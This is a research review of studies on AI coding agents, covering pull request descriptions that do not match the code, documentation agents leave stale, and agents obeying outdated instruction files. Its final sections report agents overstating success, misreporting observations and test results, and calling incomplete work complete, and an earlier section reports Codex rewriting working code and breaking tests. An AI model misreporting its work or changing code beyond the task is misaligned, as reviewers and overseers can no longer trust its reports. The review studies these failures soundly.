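Five agents wrote the pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists 21,799 (65%) from OpenAI's Codex, 4,970 from GitHub Copilot, 4,827 from Devin, 1,541 from Cursor and 459 from Claude Code. Codex had been available only since May 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). An average over the whole set therefore mostly reflects a few months of Codex's work.

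A pull request's outcome also depends heavily on the agent. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, and that the median time from opening to merging or closing was about a minute. For Copilot, the figures were 43% and 13 hours. Any fault that is more common in Copilot's descriptions will therefore tend to correlate with rejection and delay, even if nobody reads the descriptions.

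The dataset's makers recognise agents' pull requests by bot accounts, labels and commit data, so they miss agent-written code that a person submits without any of these marks. The latest version has grown to 7,685,281 pull requests from six agents, according to *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026), but the main studies of whether descriptions match the code still use the 2025 data.

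### How the mismatch score works

Gong and colleagues studied 23,247 closed, permissively licensed pull requests from the six most common types of task. Their rule-based score flagged 406 (1.7%) for mismatches between description and code. The rate was 0.4% for Devin, 0.8% for Codex, 0.9% for Claude Code, 4.5% for Cursor and 8.7% for Copilot.

They flagged a pull request if its score fell below 0.61. The score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

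```
score = 0.3 * scope + 0.4 * file type + 0.3 * task type
```

Scope compares the description's length with the amount of code changed. File type checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. Task type checks whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". The researchers gave file type the most weight because it is the easiest to verify.

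| Parts that fail completely | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | No |
| Scope | 0.70 | No |
| Task type | 0.70 | No |
| File type | 0.60 | Yes |
| Scope and task type | 0.40 | Yes |

Suppose an agent raises the retry function's limit from three tries to five, and the description also says that it wrote tests for the new limit. If the diff contains no test file, the file type part of the score can fail completely, which brings the total to 0.60, just low enough for a flag. If the description instead falsely says that the function now waits longer before each new try, it can still score 1.00, because it has a reasonable length, mentions the right kind of file and uses suitable words.

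A very short description of a huge change can't trigger a flag through its scope score alone, although omitting significant changes is one of the faults the researchers were looking for. The scope score also depends on an agent's usual style. Watanabe and colleagues found that Copilot and Claude Code write long descriptions, while Codex uses more headings and lists. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalise short descriptions that are accurate.

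The figure of 1.7% also depends on the cut-off. At 0.59, a complete failure on file type alone would no longer produce a flag. The agents stayed in roughly the same order when the researchers tried cut-offs from 0.55 to 0.65, which supports the comparison between agents more than it supports the 1.7% figure.

### What the 1.7% can and cannot mean

On the 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 54.8%. These figures are consistent with it finding 23 of 42 clear mismatches, missing the other 19, and raising eight false alarms.

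If the same precision holds for the whole set, about 300 of the 406 flags are correct. If the same recall also holds, those 300 are 54.8% of all clear mismatches, so the total is about 550, or 2.4% of pull requests.

Recall is probably lower in the whole set, however. The researchers chose the 600 to cover different ranges of the score, and about 5% were flagged, three times the share in the whole set. The sample therefore had relatively few high-scoring pull requests, where mismatches go unflagged.

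Another estimate starts with the mismatches that the score missed, which were 19 of the 569 unflagged pull requests in the sample, or 3.3%. If the same share of all 22,841 unflagged pull requests were mismatched, that would be about 760, bringing the total to 4.6%. This estimate is probably too high, because the unflagged part of the sample is likely to have had too many low scores as well. The true figure could plausibly be between 2.4% and 4.6%, but both estimates depend on only 42 mismatches. The researchers' interval of 1.6% to 1.9% accounts for chance variation in the number of flags but not for errors in the score.

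All these figures cover only clear mismatches. Gong and colleagues counted partly accurate descriptions as aligned, so a description with one false statement among several true ones might not count as a mismatch. They also didn't score human-written pull requests, so their results can't show whether agents describe changes less accurately than people do.

### The kinds of mismatch

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 374 more flagged pull requests, for a total of 974. They judged 432 of the 974 to be partly or wholly misaligned and sorted those into eight types.

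Of the mismatched descriptions, 45.4% listed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had placeholder text, such as a title marked "[WIP]" (work in progress) or a note that the agent was starting work. The other five types of mismatch made up about 14%.

These are shares of the 432 cases, many of which the score had picked out. They are therefore likely to overrepresent faults that the score detects well, such as a mention of tests that aren't in the diff, and to underrepresent false statements about what the code does.

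The types of fault varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope made up 53% of Cursor's. Codex's cases were mostly understated scope (42%) and placeholder text (40%). A phantom change may lead a reviewer to think unfinished work is done, but the missing code can't break anything. Understated scope is arguably worse for oversight, because a reviewer who trusts the description may approve changes without knowing about them.

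### Whether bad descriptions lead to rejection

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Merging took an average of 55.8 hours for flagged pull requests and 16.0 hours for the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in agents, but this is much less clear from their figures for individual agents.

| Agent | Flagged | Merged, flagged | Merged, others | Mean hours to merge, flagged | Mean hours to merge, others |
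|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 3.4% | 59.4% | 24.0 | 70.2 |
| Codex | 128 of 16,779 | 62.5% | 87.2% | 38.6 | 5.7 |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 | 67.7% | 73.3% | 28.9 | 23.1 |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 | 45.5% | 58.3% | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 | 50.0% | 69.3% | 6.1 | 31.4 |

Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those 234. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, maintainers merged about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of unflagged ones, so the gap in merge rates shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. Most of the remaining gap comes from Codex. The differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code could easily be due to chance.

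Copilot's lower merge rate in general explains only part of the overall gap. If maintainers had merged each agent's flagged pull requests as often as its other ones, they would have merged about 69% of the flagged group, 11 points below the rate for the others. The actual rate was another 41 points lower, mainly because maintainers rejected nearly all of Copilot's flagged pull requests.

The delay also varies by agent. Maintainers merged flagged pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Claude Code faster than unflagged ones, although that comparison includes only 14 flagged pull requests. The per-agent figures leave out three of the 115 flagged pull requests that maintainers merged. The other 112 took about 34 hours on average, so the missing three must have averaged about five weeks to raise the overall average to 55.8 hours. Unflagged pull requests average about 13 hours in the per-agent figures,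 which still leaves a delay of about 21 hours, roughly half the original difference.

The extra 40 hours can include time when nobody was looking at the pull request, although Gong and colleagues describe them as wasted review effort. Flagged pull requests received fewer reviews on average (0.42 compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 compared with 0.64), which doesn't suggest that reviewers spent the extra time trying to understand them.

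### Abandoned drafts

Many of Copilot's flagged pull requests may have been unfinished. According to GitHub's guide to the agent, Copilot opens a pull request as soon as someone assigns it a task. It then adds a checklist of planned work to the description and ticks off items as it goes. When it finishes, it adds a summary of the changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports pull request templates* (2025).

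If a Copilot session ends early, the pull request still lists changes that Copilot never made. The score may flag this mismatch, and a maintainer will probably close the pull request because it contains nothing useful to merge. The interrupted session would then have caused both the mismatch and the rejection. The description may not mislead readers who see that its boxes are unticked.

Gong and colleagues' advice fits this explanation. They tell users to make sure that the agent has committed its changes, and reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) attributes 23 rejections to failures of the agent or its provider, including pull requests with no commits. In one case, Copilot had reached its request limit. Maintainers also close pull requests that they no longer need. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests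 (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that another pull request had already solved the problem in 47 of the 148 unmerged Copilot fixes it examined.

These findings don't show how many of the flagged pull requests were abandoned drafts, and maintainers rarely leave enough information to find out. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback about the reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that 38% of 600 rejected pull requests had received no meaningful human attention, so bad descriptions probably didn't cause those rejections.

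To address doubts of this kind, the researchers used a regression to estimate the link between flags and outcomes while holding constant the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed. Flagged pull requests were still accepted less often and took longer to merge, with p-values below 0.001.

This answers the objection that the result only reflects Copilot's lower merge rate. It also partly answers the objection about drafts, since an abandoned draft usually changes little code. But the model has no variable for whether the agent finished, so it can't distinguish a small finished change from a small abandoned one. A better test would be to repeat the analysis without pull requests that have empty diffs or work-in-progress titles. The gap for Codex is harder to attribute to Copilot's way of working, although the placeholder text in many of Codex's flagged descriptions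 may also indicate unfinished work.

The Copilot figures come mostly from descriptions written before GitHub changed how Copilot maintains them. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) announced on 30 July 2025, two days before AIDev's cut-off, that Copilot would update its descriptions as it responded to feedback. Until then, a description that was accurate when Copilot asked for a review could become outdated during the review.

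### Claims that a diff cannot settle

A merge is also weak evidence that a description is true. Many pull requests claim to make a program faster, which a reviewer usually can't confirm by reading the diff. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a change that Devin made to the scheduling program Cal.com. Devin reported in the description that a slow function's running time had fallen from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin opened the pull request, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

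Qi and colleagues reran 30 fixes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement their descriptions claimed, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine had no significant gain or made things worse. The researchers also managed to run 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and the claim held for six. The results show that maintainers merge some fixes whose descriptions make false claims. Because the researchers selected and tested the merged and rejected fixes differently, comparing the two groups doesn't show that maintainers can tell true claims from false ones.

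Sehgal and colleagues also checked the reason given for each claimed speed-up. For example, if a description says that the program now reads a file once instead of many times, the operating system should record fewer reads. They had an agent build test programs from the code without seeing the description, so that it couldn't design a test to suit the claim. Of 82 pull requests, 32 made the program faster, 28 made no clear difference and 22 made it slower. In 34 of the 82, the tests showed the effect expected from the stated reason.

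Copilot described one change to the photo program iPhotron as making it faster by loading pictures only when needed. The program did become 12% faster, but it made about three and a half times as many requests to the operating system and read more than twice as much data, so the description was apparently wrong about the cause. Copilot also said it had changed the machine-learning tool MLflow to transfer files in larger pieces, and the number of reads fell by three quarters, which fits that description.

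Some claims may have failed because the test didn't recreate the conditions in which the change helps. A cache, for example, is useful only if the program requests the same data more than once. Even so, these results concern the kind of mismatch that Gong and colleagues' score can't detect, where a description mentions the right files and task but is wrong about what the change does.

### Agents compared with people

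Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared agents' descriptions with human-written ones. They measured descriptions in a sample of 647 of the same 33,596 agent pull requests and 571 of 6,618 by people. Agents scored higher than people on messages for single commits, with a median of 0.72 to 0.68, but slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests, at 0.86 to 0.88.

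Both measures compare the vectors, or lists of numbers, that an embedding model produces. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Texts about the same subject in similar words usually score high.

For commits, Pham and Ghaleb had a language model write a message from the diff, then measured how similar the real message was to it. Agents may score higher on this measure simply because they write like other models. The measure also tends to favour messages that restate the change over those that explain it. A model could write something close to "Raise the number of tries from three to five" from the diff, but not "Stop the failures we had during last spring's outage", which a reviewer may need more. GPT-4o also graded the commit messages,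 giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people 2, but Pham and Ghaleb warn that it may favour text by other models.

For whole pull requests, the description was compared with the commit messages, not with the code. If an agent wrongly writes in both that a function waits between retries, the two texts still match.

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into one summary. But the median agent pull request in their study has only one commit, so in at least half the cases there was nothing to combine. An agent might also score lower because its description contains useful information that the commit message lacks. The difference is small in any case, and they acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture whether a description is factually correct.

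### Similar text can be false

Gong and colleagues' embedding detector likely did so badly in part because embedding models can rate a false description as closer to a true one than an accurate paraphrase is. If the code makes five tries, "retries up to three times after a timeout" is false, but an embedding model will usually rate it as very similar to "retries up to five times after a timeout", which differs by one word. "Gives up when the fifth attempt gets no answer" is also true but uses almost none of the same words, so it may well score lower than the false sentence.

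Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, tested similarity against human judgements. They trained three small language models to write commit messages and code review comments from diffs, then read 268 messages and 264 comments from each. In one case, the model's message had the right subject and wording but said the change fixed a problem "for protocol version 3", when the code dealt with versions below 3.

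Between 14.2% and 21.6% of the commit messages contained what the researchers call hallucinations, depending on the model. Most of these contradicted or misrepresented the code change, and a few had other faults, such as copying the input. For review comments, the range was 42.8% to 47.0%. One comment recommended passing a setting to a function that already received it, and ignored the new value the change added. The researchers were unsure about up to 16% of the messages and up to 43% of the comments, often because they needed to know more about the project.

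They then checked whether automatic measures could pick out the bad messages. They scored each measure by its AUC, which here is the chance that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen bad message than to a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For commit messages, three measures of similarity between the message and the code scored 0.52, 0.59 and 0.62, all above 0.5, so the bad messages were, if anything, slightly more similar to the code than the good ones. A model that copies names from the diff can easily write a sentence that resembles the code but describes it incorrectly. Combining several kinds of measure, including how confident a model was in each word, raised the AUC to 0.75.

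The rate of around one in five doesn't contradict the 1.7% for agents' pull requests. Liu and colleagues read every message in their sample, while Gong and colleagues used a score that checks a few outward features and looked only for clear mismatches. The models Liu and colleagues studied were also much weaker than current coding agents, with at most eight billion parameters, and were given only fragments of the code. An agent that has just made a change has been given the task and can read the whole project, so it should make fewer such mistakes.

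The higher rate for review comments matters because agents now review one another's pull requests. A review comment has to identify a problem rather than just summarise the diff, and a model can invent one. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a comment warning about a database attack in a change unrelated to databases. Such comments may lead developers to change correct code or, after they have seen several, to ignore accurate comments.

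## Documentation that agents leave out of date, and agents that read it

READMEs, guides and instruction files describe the whole project, so a code change can make them false even if the pull request description, which covers only that change, is accurate. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn examined 29,669 pull requests from the AIDev dataset in which agents changed code, and found that 63.2% changed no documentation file.

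Agents left the documentation unchanged in 55.2% of merged pull requests that added a feature, 76.8% of those that fixed a bug and 77.5% of refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The rate ranged from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. Excluding Codex, which wrote most of the pull requests, only raises the overall figure to 65.3%. Every agent updated documentation 1.6 to 2.1 times as often for features as for fixes, so the difference between tasks doesn't come from different agents doing different work.

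### What the 63.2% measures

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn call this drift, but they counted missing edits, not false text. Refactorings have the highest rate, though they often need no new documentation. Configuration files count as code, so changing one setting without editing the README counts as drift. The count can also miss false text, because an agent that corrects one guide and leaves three others wrong is counted as having updated the documentation. To find out how often text becomes false, someone would have to read a sample of changes alongside the project's documentation, which the researchers leave to future work.

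The count also leaves out comments and docstrings, which agents may edit instead. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,478 agent pull requests labelled as documentation work with 519 by people. It found that 29.0% of the agents' pull requests and 16.6% of the people's changed no documentation files. The researchers treat this as a breach of labelling conventions, but some of these pull requests probably edited documentation inside code files.

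There is also no human figure to compare with the 63.2%, because AIDev doesn't list which files people changed in their pull requests, and the studies of human-written projects mostly counted comments. Without that figure, it's unclear whether agents skip the documentation more or less often than people in the same projects do when making similar changes. Yamasaki and colleagues retrieved the missing file lists from GitHub, but only for documentation work. The same method would probably work for ordinary code changes.

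A second study of AIDev agrees with the first, though it isn't independent confirmation because the two used largely the same pull requests. In the data from Gao and Chen (2026), *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, 37.0% of the 28,574 agent pull requests that changed code also changed documentation, and 63.0% didn't. The paper reports a higher figure of 41.5% for all 33,097 agent pull requests, but that total includes pull requests that changed no code, among them the 9.6% that changed only documentation.

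The ten largest projects supplied 44.7% of the pull requests in Gao and Chen's data. Allowing for these projects' large share, Gao and Chen estimate that 32% of all pull requests changed both code and documentation, with a range of 24% to 39%.

### Documentation and later fixes

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn then checked whether undocumented changes needed more fixes later. They got opposite answers depending on whether they counted pull requests or files. The figures below cover the 30 days after each merge.

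| | Documentation changed | Documentation not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average later fixes per pull request | 3.78 | 2.11 |
| Average code files per pull request | 16.34 | 4.17 |
| Changed code files that had a later fix | 14.1% | 15.3% |

Documented pull requests had 79% more later fixes (first row), but this isn't good evidence that documentation does harm, because they also changed about four times as many code files and a fix to any of those files counted. Each of their files was slightly less likely to need a fix than a file in an undocumented pull request. Because they changed so many more files, multiplying the second row by the third still gives about 2.3 files with a later fix per documented pull request and 0.6 per undocumented one.

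Size is a confounder here because it is related to both documentation and fixes, so it can create or hide a link between them. The researchers first compared pull requests with similar numbers of code files. The documented ones still had more fixes, partly because a later fix could also match one of their documentation files. Counting individual code files removed that problem. Undocumented files were then 8.6% more likely to have a fix within 30 days, 11.3% within 60 and 11.7% within 90. These are relative differences, and the absolute gap is 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

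A gap this small could easily come from other confounders, because the comparison doesn't control for the type of task, the agent or the project. For example, bug fixes rarely include documentation, and a file that has just needed one fix may be more likely to need another. Counting files also gives a pull request that changes 500 files 500 times the weight of one that changes a single file. If many of the largest pull requests make the same trivial edit in every file, they add hundreds of low-risk files to the documented group. The comparison also counts later fixes only if they come from agents' pull requests, so it misses bugs that people fixed directly.

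Documented changes also merged faster, in a median of 40 seconds compared with 184 for the rest. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn suggest that documentation may make a change easier to understand, but hardly anyone can review a large change in 40 seconds. Agents may update documentation more often in projects that merge automatically, which would also explain the difference.

The researchers also checked whether documentation was added later. Within 90 days, 24.0% of the files changed without documentation were changed again in a pull request that included some, compared with 48.2% of the files changed with it. Part of this difference comes from projects having different habits. Within the same project, the difference was 18.9 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (3.0 to 34.8). The 24.0% may overstate how often someone added the missing documentation, because the later documentation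 could be about something else. It could also be too low, because most of the pull requests date from the last three months of the data, so many files had less than 90 days of follow-up.

### What agents do with documentation

Gao and Chen also studied 557 real coding sessions that developers contributed to SWE-chat, a public collection. Agents read or wrote documentation in 57% of the sessions. Instruction files accounted for 35% of these reads and writes, and plans and notes that agents had written for themselves accounted for another 25%. Reference pages for programming interfaces, a traditional focus of documentation research, accounted for 1.3%.

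The researchers found no recorded case of an agent explicitly checking code against a document. Agents ran a test within three steps of consulting documentation 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the sessions. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the stage of the work. An agent could still compare a document with the code in its reasoning, which the logs don't record. But if agents take documents on trust, a false sentence can mislead them as it can mislead a person.

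Agents also tend to write documentation after the code. When a pull request changed the two in different commits, the code came first 4.7 times as often as the documentation did. This order lets the agent describe what it actually built, but also makes the documentation the easiest part to skip.

### How often instruction files are wrong

Instruction files matter most here because an agent usually loads them at the start of every session. Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files written by language models changed agents' behaviour and raised costs without significantly improving accuracy.

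Studies differ on how often people update these files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after first committing them, while Zarzycki found that popular open-source projects had edited 81.8% of their instructions at least once. The company figure also covers other files, such as tool settings and saved commands, which may need fewer changes. Neither figure measures accuracy, since unedited files can still be correct and edited files can still contain old mistakes. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers mostly add to instruction files and rarely delete anything.

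Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched for names that had disappeared from the code, using the method Tan and colleagues developed for READMEs. They flagged at least one name as stale in 23.0% of 356 projects. The flagged names made up only 230 of 18,048, or 1.3%, and when they checked 50 of them by hand, 32 were stale. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise rate.

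A larger study found a similarly low error rate for file and folder paths. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 paths in the instruction files of open-source projects. They couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of those were examples or pointed to files that the program creates when it runs. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the paths were actually wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. Slightly more than half of the wrong paths had been wrong from the start.

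They also tracked paths that had been correct when written. About 1% became stale each month. By the end of the study, developers or their agents had corrected or removed 61% of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days. People and agents therefore tend to fix a stale path immediately or leave it for a long time.

Rules about the code were much less reliable. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, at least 33 were already false when written. One project banned a library from its main code, but that code used the library in 107 places. Many of these rules seem to describe what the team wanted the code to become. An agent may not be able to tell such a goal from an outdated description, because the code breaks the rule in both cases.

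### When the file and the code disagree

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) first tested agents by giving them a written coding standard and existing code that broke it. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials. They did so even when the code used the better practice and the standard required the worse one, such as storing money in a form that causes rounding errors. Agents chose the better practice every time with a correct standard, 33% of the time with no standard, and never with a wrong one. A wrong standard was therefore worse than none, because it stopped agents from learning from the code.

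Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested this on 40 small Python projects. In one, the instruction file had a rule to report messages with `print`, but all the existing code used Python's logging system. Two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Xu and Wu tested each pair of conventions both ways, swapping which one was in the file and which was in the code, to keep the models' own preferences from deciding the result.

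The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but usually still followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 of them.

The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. It instructed agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices. They also reported conflicts in all 160 runs, stopped rewriting existing code, and passed every test.

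Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how agents receive information. The agent software passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over tool output so that an attacker can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The success of the added sentence fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, since a clear instruction about which source to prefer would probably work whatever the cause.

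The sentence also depends on the code being right. The code was right by design in these projects, but it isn't for many of the rules that Ghimire and Damian found. In one project, the instruction file prohibited a user-interface library because the team was removing it, but 132 imports remained. An agent with the added sentence might follow the old code and use the library again. Teams could reduce this risk by marking which rules are goals and which describe the current code. The request to report inconsistencies is useful in either case because it lets a person decide.

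### Stale paths in real projects

A wrong path usually produces an error message, but a wrong convention doesn't. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real stale lines that had each survived at least two later edits to their file. They were a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, steps for adding a component, and the location of some code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs overall. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

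| Line | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The third line had no effect because none of the bugs required the file it named. With the second line removed, some agents guessed the old folder from how the rest of the code was arranged.

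The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring only success would have shown no harm. The clearest effect was on Sonnet, which needed about 7.8 tool calls per run when the test command was stale, compared with 5.8 when it was correct. It also needed 7.8 when the line was missing, because it had to work out how to run the tests. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference in effort for the other lines or for Haiku on the test command.

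A more serious problem for oversight is that a failed test command could look like a success. The old folder no longer existed, so the command ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens long text, and that command succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests. Sonnet eventually ran real tests in all 40 runs, but an agent that stopped after the first check could have reported a successful test that never ran.

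Agents used a stale path in 133 runs and told the user about the mismatch in only 21 of them. None suggested correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The task was only to fix a bug, so leaving other files alone was reasonable, and some users would object to unrequested edits. But if the agent doesn't mention the mismatch, the maintainer doesn't learn from it that the file needs correcting.

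### From one agent to the next

These findings suggest a loop. An agent moves some tests and doesn't update AGENTS.md. The next agent loads the file, runs the old command, finds the tests another way and completes its task without correcting the command. The agent after that has the same problem.

The experiments directly measured the later steps, in which agents follow a stale line and don't repair it. The evidence for the first step is weaker. Agents often change code without changing documentation, but nobody has counted how often this makes an instruction false. Ghimire and Damian's figures for stale paths combine changes by people and by agents. The same figures also show that the loop often ends early, because many commits that move code also correct the path.

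Agents write instructions as well as read them. In the AIDev data, Gao and Chen found 692 pull requests that changed AGENTS.md and 362 that changed CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki found that 17.7% of projects' instructions first appeared in a commit marked as AI-assisted, and that 41.7% had at least one such commit in their history. These marks miss some AI-assisted work and don't show which sentences an agent wrote. There is no sign that agents write worse instructions, though. Ghimire and Damian couldn't find 4.9% of the paths named in files that agents had visibly helped create, compared with 5.5% in the others.

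People could break the loop by correcting what agents write, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Yamasaki and colleagues found 119 files in which a person's commit followed an agent's. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, which could mean that the text was good or that nobody had checked it.

No study has yet tracked whether agents in a real project act on instructions that another agent's commit made false. Researchers would have to find such instructions, then check later session logs for agents that followed them. They would also need to know how often everyday tasks involve those instructions, because a stale test command could affect almost every task in a project, while a stale path to a file that nobody needs may never matter.

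## What agents report about their work in real coding sessions

The log of a coding session records both what the agent did and what it reported doing, so researchers can compare the two. It also contains the user's replies, which often show that something in the report was wrong.

### Who shares session logs

The main studies use logs from two tools. One, Entire.io, records a developer's sessions with coding agents and links each session to the commits it produced. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected these logs from public projects whose developers had opted in. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, over three times as many sessions as in their first release that April. Claude Code accounted for 85% of the sessions in April and 69% in September. About 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own project, whose developers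 are not typical users.

The other tool, SpecStory, saves chats as text files in the project's folder, and some developers publish these files along with their code. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 of these published chats with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants that work inside a code editor. Most of the projects were small and new. Two thirds had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days.

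Neither source covers companies' private code, and both depend on developers willing to publish their conversations. SWE-chat also misses some of the worst sessions because Entire publishes a log only with a commit. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, the log never appears. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session, and the average was 73 out of 100. They calculate that the average would be 59 if another fifth of all sessions had been thrown away like this and scored zero.

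Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay on agents that oversell their work, cautions that its author often gives agents very difficult tasks or tasks whose results are hard to check. He thinks this makes overselling both more common and more visible.

### Complaints about false reports

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a later study by the same group (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), combined SpecStory's logs with an early version of SWE-chat, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About 12,200 sessions took place in code editors and 8,300 on the command line, where developers type requests into a text window and tend to hand over larger tasks. Claude Code accounted for 80% of the command-line sessions. Most of the editor logs don't identify the agent, but Cursor was the most common among those that do.

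The researchers had GPT-5.4 search each session for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the same model removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, usually by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify again, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it in.

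The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, only 17.7% of sessions would contain such a complaint. The share of sessions with a false report could still be higher, because the method misses any false claim that the developer didn't notice or handled without complaint.

A problem's share of complaints can also rise while the problem becomes less common. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but the share involving false reports rose. Suppose developers made 100 complaints per 1,000 messages at the start, 20% of them about false reports, and 60 at the end, 25% of them about false reports. Complaints about false reports would have fallen from 20 to 15 per 1,000 messages.

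Even the rise in false reports' share of complaints is uncertain. It is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within editor or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions became more common during the period, and false reports made up 26.7% of complaints in them, compared with 20.4% in editor sessions. The overall share could therefore have risen without any change in either setting. The same shift may explain part of the fall in complaints, since command-line sessions had about 0.05 episodes per user message and editor sessions had 0.13. Yang and colleagues cite this trend when they call false reporting a "growing concern", but it is weak evidence of growth.

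Tang and colleagues also found that the conversation showed a solution in only 9% of the episodes. In 91% of those solved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Their method misses cases where an agent corrects itself before anyone complains, so these figures don't show that agents rarely correct their own false reports.

### What the false claims were about

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these complaints about false reports from SWE-chat. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Because an agent may give in to an annoyed user even when it was right, they also compared each disputed claim with the work record. They collected 395 claims, but for 56 of them the record didn't contain enough information to establish what had gone wrong.

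Two of the researchers independently sorted the other 339 claims into eleven types in four categories. Their agreement was good, with an average kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some claims belong to more than one category, so the counts below add up to more than 339.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still asked for only 100. |
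| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. There were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for silent playback, but no test had isolated that component. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix. |

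Among the claims that overstated success, the most common fault was calling work complete when part of it was missing (110 claims). In another 71, the agent promised that the program would handle a situation that it didn't. In 56, the agent took a limited result as proof that the whole feature worked. For example, one agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

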